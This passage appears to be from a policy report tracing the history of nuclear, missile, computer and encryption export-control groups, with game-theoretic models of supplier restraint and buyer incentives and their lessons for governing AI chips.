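Iraq was a more serious failure for the treaty than Pakistan, because Iraq was a member. Around the time of the 1990–91 Gulf War, other governments discovered that Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme. It had bought dual-use goods abroad and used them to make trigger-list items itself.

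Agreement had already become easier by the time of the discovery. At the NPT's 1990 review conference, which both buyers and suppliers attended, a committee had called on suppliers to require full-scope safeguards. The United States and Germany already did so. By March 1991 France was ready to accept them too, and it joined the NPT in August 1992. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the suppliers' working group on dual-use goods, said that governments had known about the problem before the war, but that the war helped win support for an early agreement. The British efforts over inverters support his account.

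The group met at The Hague in March 1991 and adopted new rules in Warsaw in the spring of 1992. The table's count of dual-use categories comes from *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a guide by NTI, an American non-profit organisation.

| Subject | Guidelines published in 1978 | Rules agreed in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in the buyer's country | On the exported goods | On all current and future nuclear activities |
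| Dual-use goods | Not covered | Separate list of 67 categories |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Restraint | Restraint |
| Refusals of dual-use sales | No procedure | Members notify each other and consult |
| Meetings | No fixed schedule | At least one a year |

The rule on refusals was meant to prevent backfilling, in which one supplier makes a sale that another has refused. When a member refuses to sell a dual-use item, it tells the others, and they should consult it before approving the same sale. They may still approve the sale afterwards, because each government decides on its own licences. The new safeguards rule also had exceptions for existing contracts and for exports needed to keep a plant safe, and Russia later cited safety when it sold fuel to India.

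In 1995 the NPT's members endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition of new supply. Buyers thus accepted the most important condition the suppliers had added, but not until three years after the suppliers adopted it.

### Argentina, Brazil and South Africa join

Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had all once worried the suppliers. American officials thought West Germany's 1975 nuclear deal with Brazil was too loosely safeguarded, which made them keener to start the London talks. They then hesitated to invite Brazil into the group, partly because they did not want to discuss Brazilian matters in front of the Soviet Union. South Africa built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. That year, Argentina and Brazil created a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material.

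Argentina joined the suppliers group in 1994, South Africa in 1995 and Brazil in 1996. The group looks for members that can supply or tranship listed goods, enforce export controls and belong to the NPT or an equivalent treaty. Most of its 48 members are also large importers and must give the same assurances as outsiders when they buy. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa have each chaired the group more than once.

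As members, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa continued to defend buyers' interests. In 2008 the group debated whether a supplier should consider a country's reasons for wanting enrichment, or the effect on regional stability. The three replied that such subjective tests would violate Article IV's promise of non-discrimination. Argentina and Brazil also opposed making the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, a condition of supply. A later draft would have let the two countries rely on their joint agency instead. Turkey objected in 2009 that the proposed rules could shut every Middle Eastern country out of enrichment.

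Because the group decides by consensus, its members did not agree on stricter rules for enrichment and reprocessing until 2011. Like Denmark in CoCom, the three newcomers could hold up a proposal they disliked. The other suppliers gained partners that might otherwise have sold to countries the other suppliers had refused to supply, but they had to accept slower decisions.

### Khan's customers and the waiver for India

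Khan later used his network to sell as well as buy. It supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A factory in Malaysia, which was not a member of the suppliers group, made parts for Libya. The members' controls could not stop trade between countries outside the group. In May 2004, a few months after Khan's sales became public, the group added a catch-all rule to its guidelines.

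The 2008 waiver for India did more to weaken the bargain itself. In July 2005 the United States and India announced plans for civil nuclear cooperation, although India had nuclear weapons, remained outside the NPT and did not accept full-scope safeguards. American officials asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group for an exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were the most reluctant, but they agreed on 6 September 2008 after minor changes to the text. One change added a reference to the previous day's statement by India's foreign minister, in which he restated India's moratorium on nuclear tests and its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

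India also agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, accept safeguards and an Additional Protocol for the civilian side, and follow the suppliers' guidelines. Members could then sell to the civilian plants. Supporters could argue that inspectors would see more of India's industry than before, and that a potential supplier had accepted the group's rules. But India received most of what Article IV offers without giving up its weapons. Countries that had renounced nuclear weapons got nothing extra, and the exception went to the country whose test had led to the group's creation.

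Other countries soon wanted similar treatment. An Israeli minister raised the possibility of an exemption for Israel in 2010, and Pakistan applied to join the group in May 2016. India also wanted full membership, which the United States had supported since 2010. China led the opposition at the 2016 and 2017 meetings, and said in January 2019 that India would have to sign the NPT first. India was still seeking membership when Slovakia restated its "constructive approach" to the application during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, India Gazette reported in *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

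China held India to the NPT standard while selling reactors to Pakistan, which does not meet it either. China was already supplying Pakistan when it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, and treated later sales as part of that earlier cooperation. In 2010, the members left a widely publicized proposal to sell two reactors off the agenda of their main meeting. In October 2013, the United States and India objected to another proposed sale of two reactors, and China went ahead anyway. The group could not punish China, and its members had made it harder to insist on full-scope safeguards by waiving them for India.

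Most suppliers have nevertheless kept to the 1992 rule with most buyers. The United States, Russia and China each found a way around it for a country that mattered to them strategically, and smaller suppliers either gave in or could do little to stop them.

### The fuel bank

A country that imports its reactor fuel can lose its supply in a political dispute, which gives it a respectable reason to want an enrichment plant. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan to weaken that reason. The storage facility opened in 2017 and received its fuel in 2019. A member country that cannot get fuel from the market or from another government can buy some from the reserve at the market price, if it has full-scope safeguards and has not broken them.

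The bank holds up to 90 tonnes, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. This is far less than Eisenhower proposed, but unlike the 1956 statute, it gives buyers a stock of fuel that no single supplier can withhold. It is less useful to a government that wants to enrich uranium for profit or prestige. According to NTI, Australia, Canada, South Africa and South Korea were all interested in commercial enrichment in 2008, and a fuel reserve does not help a country sell its own fuel.

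### Nuclear lessons for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of the technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz finds that many do not depend on the two technologies being closely alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, some look for mistakes to avoid, and others cite past proposals to show that governments have considered sweeping controls.

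The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, is one mistake that Hatz's sources discuss. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 analysis that Hatz cites, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers see a common benefit in restraint. According to another work in the review, a club of advanced states could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Buyers have made the same criticism of the nuclear rules.

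The closest parallel is between advanced chips and fissionable material, since both are physical inputs that few countries can make. Several of the works base proposals for controlling AI on this parallel. But chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones would be harder for inspectors to detect. Open-weight models also have no nuclear equivalent. Hatz's sources add that AI develops faster, that private companies lead the work, and that governments do not agree on the danger the way they did after Hiroshima.

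AI is also a general-purpose technology, which may be the greatest obstacle to a bargain like the NPT. A country that buys nuclear technology gives up one kind of weapon but can still generate electricity, and inspectors can measure whether uranium is missing. Governments have not agreed on what a buyer of AI would give up, and the same chips can run hospital software or a military programme. According to one work in the review, any agreement with inspections will depend on making permitted AI systems easier to tell apart from forbidden ones.

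Buyers may also have less reason to join an AI agency than they had to join the IAEA. In CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023), Carl Robichaud, who worked on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, said that most countries value the IAEA for its practical help: "They're in it for the carrots." He doubted that an AI agency would have as much to offer, because the market might spread the benefits of AI without one. His doubt is less persuasive now that chips are scarce and suppliers can offer buyers a place in the queue.

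## Voluntary control groups, computer tiers and encryption, 1985 to 2022

Supplier states formed three more groups after the nuclear one. The Australia Group (1985) covers chemical and biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime, or MTCR (1987), covers missiles and drones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) covers conventional arms and a long list of dual-use goods that includes computers and chips. Over the same years, the United States restricted exports of fast computers and encryption software, mostly under its own rules, but it had greatly relaxed both sets of controls by 2002.

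### Common lists, national decisions

All three groups are informal and work much like the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Members agree on a list of goods by consensus, apply it through their own licensing laws and tell each other when they refuse a licence. A member that breaks the rules faces no penalty from the group. By its own description, the MTCR has no system for verifying compliance. Its members raise questions about each other's conduct bilaterally.

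The Australia Group began after United Nations investigators looked into chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war and found that ingredients and equipment had come from several Western countries. It has grown from 15 members to 42 states and the European Union (Brockmann 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). Australia always chairs the group and pays for its secretariat. The five control lists range from the ingredients of chemical weapons to plant diseases. In 2002 the members also adopted a catch-all clause for unlisted goods, the first in any regime's public guidelines according to their statement, as reproduced by the Acronym Institute. The missile group adopted a similar clause in 2003.

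The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which now has 35 members. Its strictest rules cover Category I, which includes rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and their main parts. Members should almost never export these items and may never export a factory for making them. They judge exports of less sensitive Category II items case by case.

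The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom, had 33 founding members, including Russia and neutral Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland. Its *Basic Documents* (2015) state that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Each government has sole responsibility for its own sales, whereas CoCom's members could veto one another's.

### When one member sells what another has refused

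The groups differ most in their rules on backfilling, or selling what another member has refused to sell, which officials call undercutting. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) and the MTCR's rules require members to consult the refusing government before the sale, while Wassenaar requires only a notice afterwards.

| Group | Duty of a member that wants to make the sale | Limits of the rule |
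|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | Consult the member that refused before granting a licence | Covers only essentially identical goods for the same customer, and no refusals under catch-all rules |
| MTCR | Consult the member that refused before considering the export | Covers only listed items |
| Wassenaar | Tell all members within 60 days of approving the sale | Covers only sensitive items that another member refused in the past three years |

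None of these rules forbids the sale, but a government that hears of it in advance can explain its own refusal and perhaps share intelligence about the buyer. Under Wassenaar, it may not learn that a competitor has taken the order until the goods have left.

Wassenaar members share even less about the ordinary goods on their list. The Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) asks them to report refusals of these goods only as totals, twice a year. The suggested contents include the destination country and the type of item but not the customer's name, so an official in another country could not use the report to recognise the same buyer. The Australia Group's rule has a smaller gap. It applies only to the same customer, so a refused buyer could try again in another country through a different company.

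### What India and South Korea gained by joining

Joining the MTCR does not give a country the right to buy missile technology. The guidelines do not distinguish between sales to members and sales to outsiders, and the members have stated that none of them is obliged to supply another. An applicant needs effective export controls and the approval of every member.

According to Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, India was at first sceptical of the supplier groups because it feared that they were keeping advanced technology from it. When it joined the MTCR in 2016, it accepted the group's limits on its own exports but kept the long-range missiles it already had. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, suggests that India may have joined partly to make those missiles seem more legitimate to other members. Membership also gave India a veto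 over new members, so it can now help to keep out China, whose application, made in the 2000s, stalled because members were worried about its exports. China has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

South Korea got a more tangible benefit when it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2001. It had promised Washington to keep the range of its own missiles below 180 kilometres, and that year the limit rose to 300. Membership did not give it access to large American drones, because many of them fell into Category I. In July 2020 the United States reinterpreted the guidelines and began to treat some drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists help for allies such as South Korea among the reasons, along with rising demand and China's spread of drones. China was outside the regime and had no duty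 to limit its exports, so members were probably losing customers by limiting theirs.

### The supercomputer agreement with Japan

American firms made almost all the early supercomputers. After Japanese firms began making them too in the early 1980s, the American and Japanese governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate sales to other countries. CoCom already covered sales to communist states, so the agreement mainly concerned sales to non-communist countries.

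Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that the controls worked until the mid- to late 1980s. The computers were large, few in number and dependent on long-term support from their makers, so it was hard to buy and run one secretly. Much the same is true of EUV machines today.

Buyers had little choice but to accept what suppliers would sell them. India asked for a two-processor Cray supercomputer, but the US government considered it too advanced to sell to a country with close ties to the Soviet Union. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, India settled for a less sophisticated machine days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington in 1987.

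Coordination was difficult even between two suppliers, the United States and Japan. American manufacturers complained that Japan enforced the rules loosely and let its firms sell where American firms could not. A 1991 White House statement set out stricter procedures (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1991). It defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and the two governments would consult before each sale to a country of concern. They also hoped to bring in European suppliers.

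Two years later the United States raised its threshold to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's agreement. Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500, according to a report for the US Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* describes a State Department memo that proposed ending the agreement unless Japan loosened its controls further. The Wisconsin Project was campaigning against the change, but the dispute over the thresholds supports its account. The US computer industry wanted to sell, and Washington was now pressing its only partner to loosen controls, whereas in CoCom it had usually pressed reluctant allies to tighten them.

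### Four tiers of countries

President Clinton announced a broader reform on 6 October 1995 that divided countries into four groups. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) turned these groups into law as Computer Tiers 1 to 4. The American AI rule of January 2025 similarly sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Main members in 1996 | When an exporter needed an individual licence |
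|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Turkey, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand | Never |
| 2 | South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, South Africa, most of South America and South-East Asia, parts of Central Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, India, Pakistan, Vietnam, the former Soviet Union, most of the Middle East and North Africa | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons users, above 7,000 for anyone |
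| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Almost always, and officials would normally refuse |

Licences for the fastest computers could require safeguards at the buyer's site. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that officials placed a country according to its adherence to the supplier groups, its relations with the United States and the risk that it would pass computers on. Joining a group did not guarantee a place in Tier 1. Argentina and South Africa belonged to the MTCR by 1995 but started in Tier 2, and stayed there after a White House decision of July 1999 moved Brazil, Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic to Tier 1. South Korea and Taiwan, now indispensable suppliers of AI hardware, were also in Tier 2.

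### How ordinary computers overtook the limits

The administration did not expect the thresholds to last. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers*, the fact sheet that announced the reform, predicted that machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available within two years. The administration hoped the new rules would remain effective for 18 to 24 months.

By 1999 a single Pentium III, a processor for ordinary personal computers, was rated at 1,300 MTOPS. Jones pointed out in Tech Monitor that an exporter could in theory need government approval to send China a workstation with two of them. That July the White House declared computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS "uncontrollable" because they were so widely available. A new desktop computer in 2004 typically ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1991.

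The US government kept raising the limits. For civilian buyers in Tier 3, the level at which an exporter needed a licence rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 12,300 in the 1999 reform, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. This was a 27-fold increase in six years, doubling about every 15 months on average.

Congress made it harder for export limits to keep up with advances in computing. After Americans learned in 1997 that US-made computers had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and Chinese research sites with possible military links, Congress required exporters to give notice of Tier 3 sales above 2,000 MTOPS and officials to check the machines after delivery. To raise the notice threshold, the president had to justify the change to Congress and wait six months. Because limits were doubling every 15 months, a new threshold would already be about a quarter too low when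 it took effect.

The checks did not work well either. China allowed none until 1998, and by January 2002 American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for computers that no longer needed controls. In the Russian case, the United States wanted 16 IBM machines back from the weapons centre at Sarov, but after two years of talks it accepted their transfer to a new commercial computing centre in the same town.

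A faster review process would have helped only a little, because the rules measured the speed of a single machine and buyers could link many cheap ones. The American Electronics Association compared turning workstations into supercomputers to building with Lego. In January 2001 Clinton relaxed the controls for the sixth time since 1993 (Wagner, *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*). Clinton now favoured abolishing the controls, but the 1997 law still required them.

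### Encryption and the limits of controlling code

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition. American companies generally sold software with 128-bit keys at home and weaker versions, often with 40-bit keys, abroad.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit system has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. A hundred computers that each tested a million keys a second could try all of them in about three hours. The same computers would need 2⁸⁸ times as long to try every 128-bit key.

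Foreign customers did not have to accept the weaker product. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program, PGP, for free, and people soon copied it abroad over the internet. No government could recall the copies, as is true of open-weight AI models today. The mathematics was also public, so foreign firms could write their own strong encryption products and sell them to customers American firms could not serve.

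Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, attributes the end of the controls to open-source software, collective pressure from Europe and commercial demand, rather than to a change of approach in the US government. This slightly overstates the case, because the government still had to rewrite its rules, though these pressures gave it good reason to. In January 2000 it let companies sell strong encryption to most private customers abroad after a technical review. Later that year it gave the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan and Poland, easier terms than the rest of the world.

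Europe therefore gained first. It was a large market that could make its own products, and its governments acted together. African countries benefited later from a change they had done little to bring about. American software companies gained too, since they could at last offer foreign customers the same product as their competitors.

### Russia's veto and the move to smaller groups

When computers and encryption outgrew US export controls, the United States could change those controls by itself. Wassenaar's lists are harder to change, because all 42 members have to agree. Many other countries also depend on these lists. The European Union builds its dual-use list from those of the supplier groups, and Taiwan, which is not a member, has adopted similar controls.

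Adding a technology to the Wassenaar control list could take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, additions often became impossible because Russia vetoed them while Western governments were cutting off its supply of technology. The other members could not expel Russia because Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure, and creating one would require Russia's consent. Trying to expel it might also have driven out other members.

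The consensus requirement alone does not explain the deadlock. The Australia Group also decides by consensus, but it is the only one of the four groups without Russia. Brockmann finds that it has been the most consistent in agreeing on changes to its lists, though it has had no major reform in ten years.

Wassenaar's members got around the veto by discussing controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing in the group and then adopting them separately at home. France, Britain, Canada and Japan were among those that did so in 2024. In September of that year the United States created a licence exception that let companies ship 24 technologies without an individual licence to countries with equivalent controls. Nine European countries, Japan and Australia had adopted or announced such controls. The United States had offered the neutral countries a similar exchange in 1985 under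 section 5(k).

Smaller groups can act faster, but they leave gaps. Goods move freely within the European Union, so a company could send an item from a member state that controls it to one that does not, and export it from there. A smaller group may also find it harder to persuade buyers that its rules are fair. Wassenaar's controls apply in principle to every destination, whereas a list drawn up only by American allies can look like a measure against China. CSIS reports that European governments were wary of that impression. China has sponsored three UN General Assembly resolutions on the peaceful use of technology, which Brockmann counts as part of developing countries' renewed criticism of the supplier groups.

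Wassenaar still operates. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* notes that the supplier groups made small updates to their lists in 2025, although the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings that March. SIPRI has suggested that Wassenaar could add entries for particularly sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition, but Russia could veto those as well.

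## What scholars concluded about when supplier groups hold

Supplier groups from CoCom to Wassenaar have depended on governments to refuse sales that their own firms wanted to make. Economists studied a similar problem in price cartels, whose members agree to sell less so that they can charge more. Political scientists later used the comparison to explain why nuclear suppliers cooperated in some decades and competed in others, and they had enough nuclear trade records to test the explanation.

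### Price cartels and security cartels

Members of a price cartel or a supplier group do better if they all hold back than if none of them does, but each could do better still by selling while the others hold back. A cartel member does this by undercutting the agreed price, and a member of a supplier group does it by backfilling, which means making a sale that another member has refused.

Firms in a supplier group lose money because the group turns particular customers away, whereas a price cartel sells to anyone who pays and its members profit from the shortage it creates. The supplier group's governments gain security in return, but so do friendly countries that gave up no sales. Each government is therefore tempted to keep selling while others refuse.

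Supplier groups also find it harder than price cartels to punish a cheat. A price cartel can cut its own prices until cheating is unprofitable. If one government sells advanced chips to an adversary, the others would only make things worse by selling more. They have to find another penalty, such as withholding something the offender needs, which is how the United States put pressure on neutral Sweden in 1951.

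George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) explains why secret price cuts undermine collusion. If firms can see each other's prices, they can match a price cut at once, and the firm that made it gains little. A secret discount is profitable until rivals detect it, and they have to rely on indirect signs, such as lost customers, that are hard to tell from bad luck. Stigler expected collusion to work worst against large buyers, because one hidden concession can win a lot of business. He expected it to work best when every price becomes public, as when a government opens sealed bids and announces them.

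The refusal notices that Australia Group members send each other partly substitute for public prices. But a government that refuses an export licence has even less evidence of undercutting than Stigler's firms have. Its own exporters have already lost the customer, so it cannot tell from their orders whether a foreign competitor has made the sale. It needs intelligence reports or an informant to find out.

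Claude d'Aspremont and three co-authors examined who stays in a cartel in *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983). In their model, some firms form a cartel and set the price, while the rest accept that price and sell as much as they like. Outsiders earn more than members, because they get the high price without cutting output. A member may still prefer to stay, since the price would fall if it left. Let M(k) be each member's profit when k firms belong, and F(k) each outsider's profit. The cartel is stable if it passes two tests:

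- M(k) ≥ F(k − 1), so that no member gains by leaving
- F(k) ≥ M(k + 1), so that no outsider gains by joining

With a finite number of firms, at least one group size is always stable, but that group may be small, and the firms outside it may be content to stay out.

Whether a supplier group holds depends less on how many members it has than on whether anyone outside it can make the goods. If a single outsider can supply everything the target wants, the members' restraint achieves nothing and they may as well sell too. If no outsider can, any member that leaves destroys the benefit by itself, and each member knows this. The Dutch government, for example, cannot assume that another country would stop the sale of an EUV machine, or that another country would make the sale if it refused.

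AI suppliers also differ from cartel members because many of them make different products. Japanese wafers can't replace Dutch lithography machines, so backfilling is a danger mainly where several countries compete, as in memory and some chipmaking tools. An excluded country that wants to make its own chips must find every input it lacks, so one supplier's defection does the most damage when it provides the last missing input.

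### How patient a supplier must be

A simple repeated game shows what keeps a supplier from cheating. In each period, say a year, a supplier earns C if everyone shows restraint, D if it cheats while the others hold back, and N once the agreement has collapsed and everyone sells. D is larger than C, which is larger than N. The supplier values earnings in the next period at d times the same earnings now, where d is between 0 and 1. A supplier that cheats earns D for L periods before the others end the agreement in response.

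Permanent restraint is worth C + dC + d²C + …, which adds up to C/(1 − d). Cheating brings D for L periods and N from then on, which is worth [(1 − dᴸ)D + dᴸN]/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good when

C ≥ (1 − dᴸ)D + dᴸN

which rearranges to

dᴸ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The fraction is what a cheat gains in each period before punishment, divided by how much its income drops when the punishment comes.

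Suppose, purely for illustration, that C = 10, D = 16 and N = 8. The fraction is then 6/8, so d must be at least 0.75 if the others respond after one period. If they respond after two, d² must be at least 0.75, so d must be at least about 0.87.

So far the payoffs could be those of a price cartel. If C also includes a security benefit of 3, which the supplier loses as soon as anyone cheats, C becomes 13, the fraction falls to 3/8, and a supplier with a d of only 0.375 will show restraint when L = 1. If the harm from cheating takes time to appear, the cheater keeps the benefit until the agreement collapses, so D becomes 19 and the fraction is 6/11.

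| Periods before punishment (L) | Lowest d with no security benefit | Lowest d if cheating destroys the benefit at once | Lowest d if the benefit lasts until collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The benefit helps only if the supplier believes that its own sale would put that benefit at risk. If a government thinks that the buyer will get the goods somewhere else anyway, or that the goods are harmless, the benefit is the same whether or not it sells, and the threshold for L = 1 goes back to 0.75. Mastanduno's account of CoCom, in which a shared view of the threat kept the allies together, is in effect about this benefit. Martin's account, which relies on threats and promises, is about changing the other payoffs.

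The weight d also depends on how long the suppliers expect their advantage to last. Suppose a government cares as much about next year as about this one, but expects the same chance each year that the target will learn to make the goods itself, which would make the agreement pointless. Then d is the chance that the advantage survives another year, and the advantage's expected life is 1/(1 − d) years. A threshold of 0.75 corresponds to four years, 0.87 to about seven and a half, and 0.375 to 1.6. A chipmaker's government that expects China to catch up in three years has some reason to sell now, unless it sees a danger in selling.

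Detection can take years, as it did with Toshiba and Kongsberg. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2026) separates detection from enforcement and notes that neither the NPT nor the IAEA has the power to enforce. L therefore also includes the time governments take to decide what to do. If they never act, as when China sold reactors to Pakistan, L is infinite and dᴸ is zero. A supplier will then show restraint only if C is at least as large as D, meaning that it prefers restraint even in the short run.

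Governments judge their chances of punishment partly from experience. Kaplow (2014) used data on violations of the nuclear non-proliferation regime to test whether an institution's track record affects later compliance. He found strong support for this effect and expected it to apply where states restrain themselves because others do. An unpunished sale can thus weaken later compliance.

In Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, states first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then enforce it in a repeated game. Patience makes enforcement easier, but it can make bargaining harder, because a government that expects to live with the terms for decades has more reason to hold out for better ones. Suppliers that would keep to an agreement can therefore still take years to reach one. France's resistance to full-scope safeguards, from 1975 until about 1991, fits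 this pattern.

### When a buyer gains by joining

A buyer's decision depends on four quantities. Let A be the value of access to the suppliers' goods, p the chance that the access lasts, K the cost of the conditions attached, and O the value of the outside option. The buyer should join if

pA − K ≥ O, or p ≥ (O + K)/A.

With illustrative values of A = 100, K = 20 and O = 50, the buyer should join if it thinks p, the chance of lasting access, is at least 0.70. If a rival supplier improves its offer and O rises to 65, p must be at least 0.85. If O exceeds 80, the buyer should not join even if lasting access is certain.

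The suppliers could win the buyer back by easing their conditions. With O at 65, cutting K from 20 to 5 brings the threshold back to 0.70. Better goods would do the same, but A would have to rise to about 121. The buyer's trust matters a good deal here, because raising p by 0.01 benefits the buyer as much as cutting K by one point.

This assumes that a buyer has nothing left when access ends, which is often too pessimistic. If F is the value of what the buyer can keep, the condition becomes pA + (1 − p)F − K ≥ O, and with F = 30 and O = 50 the threshold drops from 0.70 to 0.57. F is fairly large for a country that owns its chips and small for one that rents access to a model on the developer's servers, which keeps little beyond the answers it has already saved. The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan was a way to raise F.

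Suppliers can also use threats to lower O. Nicholas Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) concludes that American sanctions worked against nuclear programmes when the threat was credible and the country depended heavily on the United States for trade, aid or troops. Miller thinks inducements work less well. Andrew Coe doubts this in a collection of reviews of the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), because sanctions lower the value of seeking weapons and inducements raise the value of not seeking them. The buyer's condition supports Coe, because taking 10 from O has the same effect as adding 10 to pA.

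CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) argues that sanctions deter only if a government believes it can avoid them by complying. Similarly, a supplier that punishes members and non-members alike gives a buyer little reason to join. The withdrawal of two American models in June 2026 may therefore have lowered estimates of p even in countries that did not use them.

Real buyers also have more than two choices. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) studied South Korea, Singapore and India, three technically capable countries with ties to both the United States and China. All three avoided choosing between them by, for example, delaying commitments or aligning with one side only on some matters. Tran argues that delay makes sense while nobody knows which technology or set of rules will prevail, because an early commitment could lock a country into the wrong one.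 The cost K should therefore include the loss of freedom to change suppliers later. A high K may lead a buyer to accept only part of the bargain.

The two models are linked by the buyer's outside option, O. When one supplier backfills by selling what others withhold, it gives buyers an alternative to the group's offer. A group that cannot restrain its own members therefore also has to offer buyers more.

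### Superpower collusion

Scholars have usually described the NPT as either a grand bargain, in which most countries willingly gave up the bomb in return for peaceful technology and the promise of disarmament, or a cartel that the superpowers forced on everyone else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines the two in a game-theoretic model. Most countries in the model comply voluntarily because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers. A few want the bomb regardless, and the superpowers have to coerce them. Coercion is practical only because so few countries need it, and the majority complies partly because it expects the superpowers to stop the rest.

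The superpowers had to work together to share the burden of enforcement and to keep either from exploiting the other's restraint. Coe argues in Saunders and colleagues that if the United States let its allies get nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would let its own allies do so too. Neither would gain much over the other, and both would lose influence over allies that no longer needed their protection as much, so both were better off stopping everyone. Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian who reviewed the article in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), notes that Coe and Vaynman chose the word "collusion" because the two governments reached this understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted to other states' disadvantage.

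Coe and Vaynman place the change in the 1960s. Until then each superpower had seen advantages in letting selected clients have the bomb, but France and China became much more difficult allies once they had it. To test the theory, they combined archival documents with a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or broke its rules. They found that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed the spread of the bomb to any state, including some that officials only suspected of interest. They infer that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found.

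The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in the forum, thinks they give too much weight to trouble within the alliances. The Soviet Union's main worry was West Germany, and by the 1960s each superpower could devastate the other, so both wanted to stabilise Europe. Nuti also points to times when the superpowers enforced the rules selectively. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, partly because West Germany had by then accepted the NPT and partly because a nuclear India might help balance China. He thinks both governments put non-proliferation aside when something more urgent came up.

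Miller gives another explanation, that China's test in 1964 and India's in 1974 made American officials fear that one new nuclear power would lead to many. Coe replies that President Kennedy had begun to tighten policy in 1961, and that the United States still stopped most other countries from getting the bomb after six had it. These disputes are mainly about why the superpowers cooperated. Nuti's examples are stronger evidence against the claim that the superpowers enforced the rules consistently than against the claim that they needed each other's help.

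### Competition among nuclear sellers

Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that when many countries offer nuclear technology, a buyer can play them off against each other to get lower prices, better equipment and looser safeguards. Even a buyer that talks to only one supplier benefits, because that supplier knows it has competitors. In Gheorghe's example, a buyer that sets four suppliers against each other at a time can choose the four in 210 ways if there are ten suppliers, but in only five ways if there are five.

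Great powers can stop competition among suppliers by forming a cartel that bans some sales and sets common terms for the rest. Gheorghe argues that a cartel works better than sanctions or bombing alone, because a country with a willing seller can withstand sanctions or replace a destroyed plant. Whether great powers can run such a cartel depends on how many of them there are and how intense their rivalry is. Gheorghe expects regulation to be strictest when there is only one great power and weakest when several compete intensely for security.

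To test the theory, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants, using sources in eight languages, documents from twenty archives and dozens of interviews. Gheorghe also traced how India, South Korea and Romania sought nuclear technology, with varying success. The last column of the table counts the countries whose weapons programmes benefited from the nuclear market, according to Gheorghe.

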